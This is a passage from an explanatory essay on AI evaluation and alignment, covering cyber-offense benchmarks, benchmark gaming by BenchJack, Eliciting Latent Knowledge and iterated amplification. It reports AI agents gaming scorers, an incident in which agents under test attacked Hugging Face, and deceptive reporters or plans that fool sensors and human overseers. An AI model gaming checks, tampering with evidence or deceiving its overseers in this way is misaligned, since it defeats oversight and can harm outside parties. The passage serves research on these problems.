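The second part uses a flag, and here too a matching flag is not enough to count as success. The researchers read the record of each run themselves and reject flags that the agent got directly from the test environment or through a program feature that already lets users run commands.

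| Agent | Found the flaw | Broke in |
|---|---|---|
| Codex with GPT-5.6 | 88% | 20% |
| Claude Code with Claude Opus 5 | 85% | 6% |
| Kimi Code with Kimi K3 | 64% | 0% |

On the 100 tasks, the first two agents found nearly the same number of flaws but differed widely in how many they exploited. Scoring only break-ins would have made Kimi K3 look incapable, although it found most of the flaws.

Unlike ExploitGym, CyberBinGym gives credit for exploiting a flaw other than the repaired one. In several runs, Codex judged that the repaired flaw was of little use to an attacker and broke in through another. The scoring rule suits the benchmark's purpose, which is to test whether a published repair helps people attack computers that haven't installed it yet. The owner of such a computer doesn't care which flaw the attacker used. Codex also broke in on two tasks where it had failed the separate test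 for finding the repaired flaw.

But if exploiting any flaw counts, an agent might break in without any help from the repair, and that success wouldn't bear on the question. Wijayadi and colleagues checked for this in two ways. First, they had GPT-5.6 read the records of all 26 successful runs. It concluded that the repair had pointed directly to the exploited flaw in 17 runs and had influenced the search in 7 more. It found no connection in the records of the other two. GPT-5.6 had produced 20 of the 26 runs itself, so its judgment isn't independent. Second, they gave Codex 20 of the tasks with and without the repaired version. Codex broke in on five with it and two without it. That experiment is small, but its result doesn't depend on anyone's reading of a record.

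They also measured how much repeated attempts help. On 20 tasks, a single attempt by Codex succeeded 11.7% of the time on average, and at least one of three attempts succeeded on 25% of the tasks. If every task had the same chance of success, three attempts would give

$$1 - (1 - 0.117)^3 \approx 31\%.$$

The real figure is lower because the agent failed some tasks on every attempt. A benchmark that allows only one attempt still understates what an attacker who keeps trying could do.

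### Attacks with many stages

Exploiting one flaw is usually only part of an attack on an organisation. To measure the whole process, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced AI systems, built a simulated company network called "The Last Ones". The network has about 20 machines in four sections. The attack consists of 32 sequential steps, which AISI estimates would take a human expert about 20 hours. AISI's chart of the results also marks nine milestones, which the news site The Decoder describes as running from initial reconnaissance to full network takeover.

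AISI reports two measures, the average number of steps completed and the number of runs that completed all 32. If s_i is the number of steps completed in run i, and there are n runs, these are

$$\text{average steps} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} s_i, \qquad \text{completion rate} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \mathbf{1}[s_i = 32]$$

where the bracket counts 1 for a complete run and 0 for any other. The average works like a dense reward and the completion rate like a sparse one, so the completion rate was zero for every model until one got all the way through.

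They can rank two systems in opposite orders, as in this invented example:

| System | Ten runs | Average steps | Complete runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| X | 24 steps every time | 24 | 0 |
| Y | 32 steps in four runs, 10 in six | 18.8 | 4 |

System X's average makes it look more capable, but only Y ever takes over the network. If the attacker can try again after a failure, Y is more dangerous. X may be the more useful warning for someone tracking the pace of progress, because one improvement at step 25 could let it finish every time.

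In April 2026, AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* described the first complete runs. Mythos Preview completed the attack in 3 of 10 attempts and averaged 22 steps. The next best model, Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 16 steps and never completed the attack. The three complete runs contributed 96 of Mythos Preview's roughly 220 steps, so its other seven runs averaged about 18, only slightly more than Claude Opus 4.6's average. Most of Mythos Preview's lead therefore came from the runs it completed.

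GPT-5.5 also averaged about 22 steps, according to The Decoder. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, from May 2026, reports that GPT-5.5 completed 3 runs in 10 and a newer version of Mythos Preview completed 6 in 10. That is weak evidence that the newer Mythos Preview was better. If the two were equally good, it would still lead by at least three complete runs nearly one time in five by chance.

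*How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, published by AISI in July 2026, gives results for two models that anyone can download. GLM-5.2 got as far as Claude Opus 4.5, a model from November 2025, while DeepSeek V4-Pro fell short of the older Claude Sonnet 4.5. GLM-5.2 reached step 7 with slightly less computation than any other model, so a test that ended there would have ranked it first. It kept pace with Claude Opus 4.6 until step 11 and then stalled.

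Step counts don't show why a model stalls. AISI notes that the model may lack the skill for one step or the ability to keep a long plan going. Because the steps come in sequence, getting stuck on one can also leave the model's ability on later steps untested. AISI's second simulated network, "Cooling Tower", focuses on attacks on industrial equipment. The first version of Mythos Preview got stuck in the network's ordinary office computers, so its failure didn't show whether it could attack the industrial part. The newer version completed the whole network in 3 of 10 attempts.

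Neither measure covers an opponent. The networks have no active defenders, and a model loses nothing by doing things that would set off alarms. By the definition of an adversarial task, then, "The Last Ones" isn't one, because nobody in it adapts to the attacker. A model that finishes 30% of the time would finish at least once in five attempts with a probability of

$$1 - 0.7^5 \approx 83\%$$

if the attempts were independent. On a guarded network they wouldn't be, since the first failed attempt might alert the defenders and get the weakness repaired. AISI says for this reason that it can't be sure whether Mythos Preview could attack well-defended systems. It plans to add active defences, partly because undefended networks will soon be too easy to tell the best models apart.

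### Can the system influence the evidence?

Flags, step counts and judges all depend on evidence from the environment the AI system is working in. *Do Androids Dream of Breaking the Game?* (Wang, Li and colleagues, May 2026) examines how vulnerable agent benchmarks are to this problem. It introduces BenchJack, an AI-driven program that looks for ways to get a high score without doing the tasks. In tests on ten popular benchmarks for skills such as programming and using websites, BenchJack got nearly perfect scores on nine without solving a single task, and it found 219 separate flaws.

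Two design errors caused most of the problems. In some benchmarks, the agent and the scorer shared an environment, so the agent's changes to it could affect the score. In others, the scorer relied on output that the agent could influence.

The researchers also had another AI agent repair the benchmarks. The repairs stopped nearly all the original tricks, but BenchJack found new ones when it searched again. Only four benchmarks, which had kept the agent and the scorer properly apart from the start, became much safer. After up to three rounds of repair, BenchJack could cheat on fewer than 10% of their tasks, and on none of the tasks in two of them. As with the defences of KataGo, this shows only how well the benchmarks resist one particular attacker. The audit also shows only that a system could cheat, and doesn't measure how often models do so in ordinary tests.

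Adding a judge doesn't remove the problem. Suppose that a share u of the captured flags came from an unintended route, and that the judge wrongly accepts a share m of those. The share of flags that earn undeserved credit is then

$$u \cdot m.$$

With u at 40% and m at 7%, the judge reduces undeserved credit from 40% of flags to under 3%. But m stays fixed only if the agent can't affect what the judge reads. The audit of 58 ExploitGym runs measured the judges' errors on ordinary records. If an agent can delete part of the record, or leave files and explanations that make a different attack look like the intended one, m could rise towards 1, and the judge would remove almost no undeserved credit. Theorists have long discussed the similar problem of a system tampering with the sensors that people use to monitor it.

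This is a real possibility when testers are measuring how well an AI can break into computers. In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing on ExploitGym attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The research organisation METR judged that the agents' main aim seemed to be understanding the scorer rather than doing the task.

Software outside the agent's environment can log the agent's commands as they happen, so the agent can't edit the record later. The agent's own comments and files deserve less trust because it can write anything in them. ExploitGym's judges read both kinds of evidence.

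Testers can also replace some of the reading with an experiment, as CyberBinGym does when it runs the same input on the old and the repaired program. ExploitGym could also rerun each exploit on a copy of the software with only the given flaw repaired. If the exploit still worked, it must have used something else. A failure would be less conclusive, because a repair can change a program enough to break an unrelated exploit. But the agent couldn't change the result with a persuasive account of its actions, provided it had no access to the machine running the experiment.

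## Protecting a diamond: replacing a complex goal with narrow questions

Testers can rerun an exploit on a repaired program because they know what it is supposed to do. If an AI system's plans become too complex for people to follow, the best evidence of whether a plan worked may exist only inside the system. In *Eliciting latent knowledge*, a report from the Alignment Research Center (ARC), Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021) examine whether people could get at that evidence by asking the system simple questions. ARC studies how to make AI systems do what people intend. The report uses "latent knowledge" to mean facts that a system has worked out but doesn't show in its ordinary output.

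### The SmartVault

Their thought experiment is about a diamond in a building called the SmartVault. The building is full of sensors and of devices that can stop even sophisticated robberies when combined in the right way. The owner doesn't know how to operate them, so an AI system does, and the owner can only watch the room through a camera.

One part of the system, the predictor, takes the footage so far and a possible sequence of actions, and predicts what the camera will show if the vault takes those actions. The system searches through many sequences for the one whose predicted video looks best to people. Since people can't watch every video, another model learns to predict their ratings. If v(a) is the predicted video for the action sequence a, and h is the rating, the system carries out

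$$a^* = \arg\max_a\, h(v(a)).$$

The actions affect the score only through the video. A plan that stops the robber and a plan that swaps the diamond for a convincing fake both end with a video of what looks like the diamond on its pedestal, so they score the same. The score is a proxy for the diamond's safety, and in a hard robbery the fake may be the easier way to get a high one. The search picks whatever produces a good video, so this can happen even if the system doesn't want the diamond. The owner therefore has to worry about the security system as well as the robber.

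Extra cameras would help, and Christiano and colleagues favour them. But a sufficiently sophisticated plan might fool all the cameras, so the owner would have to keep adding sensors to protect the diamond from the vault's own AI.

One proposal is to use information the predictor has already computed. If a plan includes tampering with the camera, the later video depends on the tampering, so a predictor that gets the video right normally represents the tampering in some form. The owner could ask "Is the diamond still on the pedestal?" about each plan and reject the plan if the answer is no, without needing to understand how the theft worked.

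### Two reporters that training cannot tell apart

Engineers add a second output, called the reporter, to the predictor's network. The reporter has access to the predictor's internal calculations and learns to answer questions in ordinary language. The engineers train it on cases where people are sure of the answer, such as videos in which a weak AI system runs the vault and any tampering is obvious. They hope it will also answer correctly in harder cases.

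This training could produce two very different reporters. The direct translator takes what the predictor has worked out and puts it in human terms. For example, if the predictor stores what is at each point in space, the translator finds the diamond's position and checks whether that is on the pedestal. The human simulator looks only at the video and the actions, works out what a person who saw them would believe, and gives that as its answer. With z as the predictor's internal state, the two reporters are

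$$R_{\text{translator}} = T(z), \qquad R_{\text{simulator}} = B(v, a)$$

where T translates the state into human terms and B gives the belief that a person would form. These are their answers to the owner's question in four cases:

| What happens | What the camera shows | Label from a person | Direct translator | Human simulator |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody enters | Diamond | Yes | Yes | Yes |
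| A robber takes the diamond in full view | Empty pedestal | No | No | No |
| A robber takes the diamond, then hangs a photo of it in front of the camera with the edges showing | Badly faked diamond | No | No | No |
| A robber puts up a perfect screen between two camera frames, then takes the diamond | Diamond | None, because people can't tell | No | Yes |

Both reporters match every label in the first three cases, so the training data can't distinguish them. They differ in the fourth, which is the kind of case the owner needs the reporter for. If training produces the human simulator, the owner learns no more from its answer than from watching the video, because any plan that fools a person also gets a "yes".

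Wrong labels make the problem worse. Suppose people label 1,000 training cases and mark ten of them "yes" because a hidden theft fooled them. The simulator matches all 1,000 labels and the translator only 990, so training favours the simulator. Christiano and colleagues suggest penalising an answer only when people are confident it is wrong, and training an AI critic to point out how people might be mistaken. This could remove most of the wrong labels, but both reporters would still fit perfect labels equally well.

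### Trying to break the tie

Christiano and colleagues look for a solution by playing a game. A "builder" proposes a training method, and a "breaker" describes a possible situation in which it would produce a dishonest reporter. One plausible failure is enough to reject the method, because the researchers want a method that works however capable AI systems become. A counterexample shows that a method isn't guaranteed to work, though the method might still work in practice.

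One proposal is to collect better data by having a trusted person operate the vault, try to fool other people, and then label the result truthfully. A reporter that simulates an ordinary observer would get some of these cases wrong, but one that simulates an extremely careful person, who checks for every trick a human could think of, would get them right. Even that reporter would miss an attack based on physics that no human knows. AI assistants could extend what people understand, for instance by breaking hard questions into easier ones, but producing explanations that people can follow may take far more computation than training a network that merely predicts well.

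Another proposal is to penalise the human simulator for being complicated, since it has to contain a model of how people think. The trouble is that this model has a fixed size, while the translator may have to grow with the predictor. If C_H is the complexity of the simulator and C_T(n) that of the translator for a predictor of size n, the penalty favours the translator only while

$$C_T(n) < C_H.$$

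The inequality may reverse for a large enough predictor. Christiano and colleagues are more hopeful about penalising computing time, because the translator can reuse work the predictor has already done.

In January and February 2022, ARC invited the public to propose solutions. According to the Alignment Research Center's *ELK prize results*, it received 197 proposals and awarded 32 prizes of 5,000 to 20,000 dollars each. With 24 honourable mentions, the total came to 274,000 dollars. A proposal could win by overcoming every counterexample that ARC had listed so far, so the prizes don't mean that anyone solved the problem. ARC gave a counterexample to each of the main families of proposals, sometimes reusing one from the 2021 report with little change. These are four of the families:

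| Proposal | Why it might favour the translator | Counterexample |
|---|---|---|
| Reward answers that help a second AI system with a task | True answers carry useful information | The reporter makes up answers that people can't check, such as what is on the far side of the moon, and uses them as a code |
| Penalise answers that change abruptly when the world changes slightly | The simulator switches from "no" to "yes" once a theft is too quick for the camera | The predictor may store facts as sentences, where adding "not" is a small change that reverses the meaning |
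| Make the reporter use as few of the predictor's internal values as possible | The translator can stop once the predictor has worked out the theft | It may be easier to work out what people will believe than what will happen |
| Train reporters for a series of gradually stronger predictors | A small update should keep an honest reporter honest | The predictor may start to represent the world in a new way, and simulating a human may be easier than learning a new translation |

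The clearest example of the third counterexample is a robber who first rigs the camera to show the diamond forever, and then steals the diamond only if nobody can notice. Once the camera is rigged, the owner is certain to believe the diamond is safe, but it isn't yet certain that the robber will take it. A reporter that answers as early as possible can say "yes" at that point.

Some of these counterexamples require more pessimistic assumptions than the original one. The Alignment Research Center notes, for example, that it may be hard for the reporter to hide a code in its answers while keeping them consistent with each other. The contest therefore made some progress, mainly by showing what a dishonest reporter would have to do to survive training.

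### What the 2026 theorems prove

*The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (Friedl, Ward and colleagues, 2026) states the problem mathematically, using causal influence diagrams, in which arrows show what affects what. The diagrams contain facts about the world, an agent's decisions (here, its answers) and the utility that training rewards. An arrow from a fact to a decision means the agent sees that fact before it decides. In the SmartVault, no arrow can run directly from the diamond's true position to the reward, because the people who give the reward can't see it.

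An answer is truthful if it matches the facts. It is honest if it is the value that the agent itself considers most probable:

$$D = \arg\max_y P_A(Y = y \mid o)$$

Here D is the answer, Y the fact in question, o what the agent observes, and P_A the agent's own probabilities. A football referee who relies on a linesman can be honest but wrong if the linesman makes a mistake.

The first theorem is encouraging. If an agent's observations are enough to settle the right answer, and the agent is capable enough, then its honest answers are exactly the true ones. Rewarding truth would then also reward honesty. The other two theorems concern the evaluator who decides which answers to reward. Let E be the answer that the evaluator considers correct. The evaluator makes learnable mistakes if, in some training situation,

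$$\arg\max_y P(E = y \mid o) \neq \arg\max_y P(Y = y \mid o),$$

which means that the agent's best guess about the evaluator's opinion differs from its best guess about the truth. In that case, every agent that earns the highest possible reward in training is dishonest. Random slips needn't have this effect, because the agent can't predict them.

The last theorem covers an evaluator who makes no mistakes in training but would make some elsewhere. If the training method selects arbitrarily among agents that perform perfectly in training, it may select one that simulates the evaluator instead of an honest one. This extends the tie in the table of four cases to any evaluator.

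The "impossibility" in the paper's title is narrower than it sounds. The theorem proves that such a method can't guarantee honesty, but it doesn't establish how often the method would fail. It also doesn't rule out methods that prefer some of the perfect performers to others, as the penalties above are meant to do.

The theorems assume that each question asks for the value of one variable, and that the agent and the people describe the world with the same variables. The first two theorems also require that the best answer depends on the state of the world, and that the answer doesn't change the events it is about. This last requirement fits a reporter that learns from recorded videos better than one whose answers decide what the vault does next. Assuming shared variables leaves out the translation problem that Christiano and colleagues consider central, but it makes the final theorem more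 striking, because the tie remains even when there is nothing to translate.

Evidence from inside the model could help to break it. Friedl and colleagues point to work on predicting a language model's beliefs from its internal activity. One example is the "activation oracles" that Karvonen and colleagues introduced in 2025, which are language models trained to explain what is going on inside other language models. Friedl and colleagues also call for tests on models in which researchers have deliberately hidden some knowledge. The researchers know the right answer even if an ordinary observer doesn't, so they can supply the missing label in the fourth row of the table. Success in these tests may not carry over to other settings, though. The Alignment Research Center raised a similar doubt about training reporters in simulated worlds, since a reporter could translate honestly in the simulation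 but not in the real world.

### From a diamond to larger goals

Suppose somebody builds an honest reporter. Protecting a diamond is still much simpler than what people want from powerful AI. They would like to ask "Will this plan be good for humanity?", but even a person who knew all the facts might not know how to answer that.

Christiano and colleagues therefore consider only narrow questions. A narrow question already means something to the person asking it, and its right answer would be unambiguous to anyone who understood what was happening. "Is the diamond on the pedestal?" is narrow, while "Does this alien form of life have moral value?" isn't.

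The answer to a narrow question can be clear even if people couldn't understand the full explanation. An AI system might describe the world as constantly changing physical fields and have no concept of a chair. If someone asks it whether this is the chair they sat on a minute ago, it should still say yes if nothing has happened to the chair, and no if somebody has replaced it with an identical one, however exotic the method. The answer depends on why the chair looks the same. The owner of a larger vault would likewise want to know whether people look healthy on camera because they are healthy, or because someone has replaced them with actors or a recording.

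Such narrow questions may be enough, the argument goes, because people can put off the hard ones. If AI systems keep people safe, keep their options open and give them time to become wiser, people can decide later what a good future is. Until then, the systems need to answer questions such as whether people are alive and well. In a future that is going well, the answer is obvious. If it is unclear whether somebody counts as alive, something has already gone wrong, so the systems can avoid that future without settling the question.

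### The chain of delegation

To turn this into a rule for choosing actions, Christiano and colleagues split the goal up over time. Each person judges only the near future and chooses who will judge next.

1. The AI system considers many possible actions and predicts a future for each. Most of these futures contain people to whom the owner could hand over the decision, usually the owner a day later.
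2. The owner compares these people by asking narrow questions about what happened to them. In one future, the system locks the door and the owner has dinner. In another, it leaves the door open and the owner misses a meal. The owner picks the person in the first future as the next delegate.
3. That delegate chooses another from the same set of futures. Since the first delegate doesn't exist yet, the system predicts the choice.
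4. The system repeats this many times. If all goes well, the delegates become gradually wiser.
5. The system takes the action that it predicts the last delegate would like best.

In symbols, with H₀ as the owner today, P as the set of possible delegates and u_H as the preferences of person H,

$$H_{t+1} = \arg\max_{p \in P} u_{H_t}(p), \qquad a^* = \arg\max_a u_{H_{\text{last}}}(a).$$

The system calculates the whole chain now, so nobody has to wait for the last delegate. A delegate can also choose somebody else who seems wiser. Because the future is uncertain, each delegate would have to choose among probability distributions over people. Christiano and colleagues accept that this complicates the rule but expect that someone can work it out.

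An AI system couldn't predict in detail what a much wiser person would want, but they think it doesn't have to, because it can predict that later people would rather be safe and have resources, whatever they go on to do with them. An AI system that sought power for itself would have to plan similarly for its own future copies, so they hope that an equally capable helpful system could do this for people.

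The proposal makes several assumptions besides honest answers:

- It is fairly easy to keep people safe and reasonably happy while the system gathers resources and influence for them.
- People are content for AI systems to provide the basics and wait for instructions about the rest.
- The system can reason about what people want and what they will say.
- The people in the chain are basically reasonable.

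The first assumption is most doubtful when there is an opponent, who may be able to force a choice between being safe now and having influence later.

Small errors could also build up along the chain. If each handover preserved what the owner cared about with a probability of 99.9%, and the errors were independent, the chance of getting through 1,000 daily handovers would be

$$0.999^{1000} \approx 37\%,$$

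and 1,000 days is less than three years. Christiano and colleagues reply that ordinary life carries the same risk, since people's choices today affect who they will be tomorrow. That is a fair reply to the worry about gradual drift. It is less convincing about the search for a favourite delegate, because ordinary life doesn't comb through a huge number of futures for the person whom yesterday's self would rate highest. A search like that tends to find the mistakes in the ratings.

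### Subtle manipulation

Narrow questions can establish that a person has eaten and that nobody has shot them, but not that nobody has changed their values in a way they would have objected to. In one example from the report, somebody watches a ten-second advertisement by a brilliant marketer whose only aim is more paperclips. Five years later the viewer decides that paperclips are wonderful and devotes their life to making them. Nothing in between looked wrong, so each delegate in the chain would have approved of the next, and the last one would ask for paperclips.

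An honest reporter wouldn't necessarily reveal this. Christiano and colleagues allow it to call an event random if the cause is beyond human understanding, so it could describe a clever plan that works in ways people can't understand the same way it describes noise.

Their tentative answer relies on the fact that this kind of manipulation is rare unless somebody arranges it. Before watching, the viewer has no strong preference among the many advertisements they might see. Let W be the set of possible futures that look equally good to the viewer today, and let u_w(x) be how much the viewer's later self in future w likes outcome x. The system would go by the average

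$$\bar{u}(x) = \frac{1}{|W|}\sum_{w \in W} u_w(x).$$

Suppose there are 100 possible advertisements and ratings run from −1 to 1. If 99 later selves rate a world full of paperclips at −1 and the manipulated one rates it at 1, the average is −0.98, so the others outvote the manipulated self without anyone having to detect the manipulation. This depends on the upper limit. Without it, the manipulated self could rate the paperclip world at 1,000 and raise the average to about 9.

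Averaging can also fail when people's normal conditions are rare among the conditions being averaged. Suppose people stay sane only in the air they are adapted to, and in most other atmospheres would slowly lose their reason without anyone noticing. An average over all atmospheres would then favour the views of people who had lost their reason. Christiano and colleagues would give more weight to conditions like those in which humans have lived so far. They wouldn't simply trust whatever would happen by default, because the default might include a manipulator.

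The system would also have to predict what would have happened if the marketer had chosen a different advertisement. Christiano and colleagues don't know whether people could get such answers even from a system that answers narrow questions honestly, and they describe the whole idea as their current best guess.

The AI system might manipulate people too, because making them easy to please could be simpler than helping them. To prevent this, Christiano and colleagues would have people from one possible future judge another, so making the people in a future easy to please wouldn't raise that future's score.

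### When a simple question has no clear answer

The proposal works only if the narrow questions still have clear answers in every world the system considers. Readers questioned this in the comments on *ARC's first technical report*, the Alignment Research Center's post announcing the work. One reader distinguished bad situations that look good from worlds so strange that people would have to think further to decide what the right answer was. For example, if a machine takes the diamond apart atom by atom and puts it back together, it is unclear whether the same diamond is still there.

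Cotra replied that the report mostly leaves such worlds aside. It does cover a robber who uses technology beyond human understanding, as long as people can understand that the diamond is no longer in the room. Xu went further, saying the system should be able to answer questions about diamonds "no matter how alien the world gets".

Another commenter, Charlie Steiner, objected that what counts as the same diamond depends on how people think about the world, and that a system that searches through enough plans may find the cases in which those details matter. He was willing to rely on judgements that people are good at, but he opposed assuming that they are good at all the relevant ones until something goes wrong.

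The owner could partly address this objection by accepting only plans for which the answer is clearly "yes". But then the reporter has to recognise unclear cases, which also requires understanding human concepts. *Implications of automated ontology identification* raises a related puzzle. If answering correctly requires understanding human values, and people have trained the system only on objective questions, it is hard to see where it would have learned about those values.

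A perfect translator can also give the wrong answer when the diamond's location is clear. *Is ELK enough?*, which grew out of joint work with Alex Flint, John Wentworth and Rob Miles, describes a plan that permanently feeds the sensors a simulation of an undisturbed vault. From then on, the real diamond has no effect on the video. An efficient predictor could stop tracking the real diamond and reuse its internal variable for the simulated one. The translator would then answer "yes" even if a robber had taken the real diamond.

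The owner could add the question "Has anyone tampered with the sensors?" But the plan might be to build a second, smarter AI system that will keep the video looking normal by means the predictor can't foresee. The predictor may then not represent any tampering, so the owner also has to ask whether the plan creates an AI system that could tamper. As with the online bank's list of attacks on PINs, each new attack reveals a missing question, and nobody has shown where the list would end.

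One reply in the discussion is that an AI system can't exploit a fact it doesn't know. That is true of a single system, but in the SmartVault the part that searches for plans (the planner) may be separate from the predictor, so it could find a plan that exploits something the predictor has never represented. The two examples would be much weaker if the reporter could also read the planner's internal calculations, as *Is ELK enough?* concedes in the discussion, but the 2021 report doesn't require the reporter to do so.

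## Answering a large question through many small ones: iterated amplification

One person can grasp the question of whether a diamond is on its pedestal, but some questions are too big for one person even when nobody is hiding any facts. *Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts* (Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei, 2018) gives the example of managing the security of a large computer network. Nobody can take in everything that happens on such a network, so nobody can judge a defender's decisions by looking at them. Waiting several years would give better evidence, but an AI system would learn very slowly from it. A quicker measure would be a proxy that the system could game.

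Iterated amplification assumes that a person who can't answer a large question can still split it into parts and make sense of the answers.

### The training loop

The method needs a person, H, and a model in training, X. H and several copies of X work as a team, Amplify^H(X), which should answer questions a little better than X does alone.

1. The trainers draw a question from a broad collection.
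2. H asks a sub-question that would help, and a copy of X answers it. H reads the answer before choosing the next sub-question, and continues for a fixed number of them.
3. H combines the sub-answers into an answer to the original question.
4. Another model, H′, studies records of steps 2 and 3 and learns to split questions and combine answers as H does.
5. H′ takes H's place in the team, which now answers far more questions than a person would have time for.
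6. X learns to give the team's answers directly, without asking any sub-questions.
7. The improved X replaces the old copies, and the loop starts again.

In practice these steps run at the same time. Treated as separate rounds, they amount to

$$X_{n+1} \approx \text{Amplify}^{H'}(X_n).$$

At first X answers at random and is no help, so H can answer only questions easy enough to do alone. X learns to copy those answers. H can then use X's answers to work out slightly harder questions, which X then learns to answer too. With five sub-questions per split and six levels of splitting, an answer would depend on 5⁶ = 15,625 small questions. Nobody works through all of them, because X has already learned to answer questions one level down directly.

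The goal is defined by how H splits questions and combines answers, without any outside measure of a good answer. If asked to compare two designs for a city's public transport, H might ask about their usefulness, cost and risks. These questions split further, for example into how often the system would break down. H then has to decide how much disruption now is worth a better service later, and X is supposed to learn such value judgements along with the facts. Because H is a person using judgement instead of a fixed formula, H can see that one serious risk outweighs everything else, which a weighted sum might miss. However, X will also learn H's mistakes.

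### Five puzzles

Christiano and colleagues tested the loop on five puzzles, with a short program in the role of H.

| Puzzle | What the model has to find | How the program splits it | Calls to the program |
|---|---|---|---|
| Repeated shuffles | Where an item ends up after up to 63 identical shuffles | Do half the shuffles, then the other half | 7,000 |
| Chained definitions | The value of a variable defined by two others | Find the values of those two, then look up the result | 6,000 |
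| Groups of points | The label that belongs to a point's group | Find a point on the way to the labelled one, then ask for that point's label | 20,000 |
| Shortest path | The distance between two points in a network | Find the first step, then ask for the distance from there | 24,000 |
| Wildcard sums | The total of a function over all inputs that fit a pattern | Fill the first gap with 0, then with 1, and add the results | 10,000 |

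They compared the method with supervised learning, in which the model sees the right answer to every training question. With amplification, the model learned all five puzzles without those answers. This took at most modestly more training steps and about twice as much computation per question. Supervised learning used tens of millions of right answers, while amplification used the thousands of calls in the table. If a person had to supply each example, training would be affordable with thousands of examples but not with tens of millions.

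The experiment shows that a model can learn from copies of itself without going wrong, at least on puzzles with a known way to split them. The program always split the questions sensibly and got true answers to the simplest ones, such as where a single shuffle moves an item. The researchers also chose training questions that covered every sub-question that would come up. They acknowledge that none of this shows whether people can split real questions.

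### Helpers for the evaluator

*Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (Leike et al., 2018) proposes a variant called recursive reward modelling, in which the helpers assist with evaluation. In ordinary reward modelling, a user judges an agent's results, a second model learns to predict those judgements, and its predictions become the agent's reward. When the results are too complex for the user to judge, agents trained earlier on simpler tasks help. If the new agent writes novels, for example, helpers could summarise the plot, check the grammar and describe how the characters develop, and the user would judge the novel from their reports.

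This works only if judging is easier than doing and each helper's task is simpler than the new agent's. In return, the agent can look for anything the team would rate highly, not just imitate what the team could have written. But it may find a novel that is bad in some way nobody checked.

For this reason, Leike and colleagues say that the list of things to evaluate must be exhaustive. They suggest having one agent draw up the list and another look for what is missing. They leave open whether a helper's small mistakes lead to larger ones in the agent it helps to train.

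### People who see only a part

"Factored cognition" is the wider idea that people can solve hard intellectual problems in self-contained pieces, without anyone knowing the whole. Goldhaber and Evans describe a 2018 test of this idea in *Solving Math Problems by Relay*. Each of 103 volunteer programmers spent ten minutes on a problem, then passed the notes and code to someone new to it. One person working alone would have needed 20 to 90 minutes. The volunteers started 40 problems and solved four. The longest chain had 41 people and failed, probably because of a single wrong line of code that nobody found in their ten minutes.

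Fifteen of the problems had at most five players, so the low total partly reflects a lack of time. One player recalled making the most progress when an earlier player had left a self-contained step, such as writing a fast test for prime numbers. But finding a bug often required understanding both the problem and the code.

Ought (2020), a research organisation, tested whether people could check an argument by judging its steps separately. An expert read a film review and made a true or false claim about it, supported by sub-claims and short quotations. Another expert added quotations that counted against the claim. Participants who hadn't read the review each judged one step, such as whether the sub-claims, if true, would make the main claim likely. The method accepted a claim only if every step passed.

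People who saw only the claim did no better than chance. With sub-claims and quotations, the method accepted 10 of 24 true claims and only 1 of 25 false ones. But Ought chose the cut-offs for passing a step after seeing the data, and participants disagreed widely about the same step. With two other cut-offs Ought reports, only 60% of the accepted claims were true, not much higher than the 49% of all claims that were true.

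Some quotations misled people because the rest of the review was missing. For example, one false claim was that a film featured high-school activists. In the quotations, the reviewer called the characters "kids" and "brats", meaning immature adults. This was clear from the whole review but not from any short quotation.

### Summaries of summaries

Around the same time, OpenAI applied the approach to language models. In *Recursively Summarizing Books with Human Feedback*, Wu, Ouyang and colleagues (2021) trained GPT-3 to summarise novels. A program cut the book into passages, and the model summarised each one, then summarised the summaries until only one was left. People trained the model by writing summaries and choosing the better of two, and for each task they had to read only the text being summarised at that step. Feedback on whole books would have cost more than 50 times as much per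 judgement.

For the final test, two people read each of 40 popular books from 2020 and rated the model's summaries from 1 to 7. More than 5% of the best model's summaries got a 6, a score that summaries written by people also sometimes got. But on average, the model's summaries scored far lower than those written by people.

Whole-book summaries also got lower ratings than the summaries made at any single step, because they contained the errors from every level below. People rating a single step compared the summary only with the text the model had received, so a faithful summary of a mistaken summary could get a good rating.

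Other errors came from splitting the book into short passages. In *Pride and Prejudice*, someone asks for a character's hand, and the model reported a marriage proposal because it saw only a short passage and not the full chapter, which makes clear that the request is for a dance. Wu and colleagues expect similar errors with mystery novels, where an early detail turns out to matter later, and with love or resentment that builds slowly, where each sign is too small to appear in a chapter's summary.

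### A contract drafted by the other side

An opponent may know how a reviewer will split a question, and can then spread the harm across two parts so that it is hard to see in either one. OpenAI's program didn't face this problem when it divided Jane Austen's chapters, because she didn't know where the cuts would be.

Suppose a small manufacturer receives a contract of 20 clauses from a buyer's lawyers and has to decide whether signing it is better than no deal. The order is worth €100,000 and should bring a profit of €10,000, while no deal brings nothing. The manager gives each clause to a different copy of a language model and asks whether that clause could turn the deal into a loss.

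Clause 4 makes the manufacturer pay 1% of the price for each day beyond 30 that delivery takes after the order. The manufacturer always ships within 20 days, so the clause looks harmless. Clause 17 counts the goods as delivered once the buyer has inspected and signed for them. Buyers often inspect goods before signing, so this clause looks harmless too.

Read together, the two clauses let the buyer leave the goods in a warehouse until day 50, sign for them, and claim 20 days of penalties. If v_i is the value of clause i to the manufacturer when read alone, and w is the extra effect of clauses 4 and 17 together, the contract is worth

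$$V = \sum_{i=1}^{20} v_i + w_{4,17} = 10{,}000 - 20{,}000 = -10{,}000.$$

Every copy of the model judged its own clause correctly. The twenty questions simply don't cover the goal.

The manager could ask about every pair of clauses, which takes 190 questions, but the drafter could then spread the trap over three. There are 1,140 groups of three. Another option is to make the split unpredictable. If the manager deals the clauses at random into four groups of five, clauses 4 and 17 land together with a probability of 4/19. The chance that this happens at least once in ten fresh deals is

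$$1 - \left(\tfrac{15}{19}\right)^{10} \approx 91\%.$$

For a trap that needs three clauses in the same group, it is only about 30%. The copy that reads the right group must also notice the trap.

A better split starts from what the buyer might want, much as van Lamsweerde's anti-goals do. H can ask "What is the most this contract could cost us, and who controls whether we pay it?", which leads to the penalty in clause 4, then to the meaning of "delivered", and so to clause 17. Iterated amplification allows this search because H reads each answer before asking the next question. But H has to think of the right question, and a drafter who expects it can hide the harm elsewhere, such as in a rulebook that the buyer may rewrite after signing.

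### When errors add up

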